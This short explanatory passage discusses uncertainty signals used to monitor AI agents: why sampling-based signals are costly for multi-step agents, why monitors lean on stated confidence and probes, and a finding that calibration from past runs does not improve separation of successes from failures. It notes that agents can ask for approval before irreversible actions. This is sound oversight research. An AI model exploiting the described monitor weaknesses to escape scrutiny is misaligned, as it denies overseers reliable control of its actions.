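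Some uncertainty signals are hard to use with agents. Sampling ten answers at each of 50 steps takes about 500 generations, and the monitor must then compare their meanings. Comparing actions is harder than comparing sentences, because two commands that look nearly the same can have very different effects. Repeating a run may be impossible if the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted a file. Monitors for deployed agents therefore tend to rely on stated confidence and probes, which add little computation.

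A team can improve those signals somewhat with records of its own past runs. On the HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues found that 25 runs with known outcomes were often enough to improve the calibration of stated confidence, and 200 were almost always enough. But even with 200, stated confidence was no better at separating successful runs from failures. An agent can ask for approval before every action that can't be undone, regardless of its confidence score.
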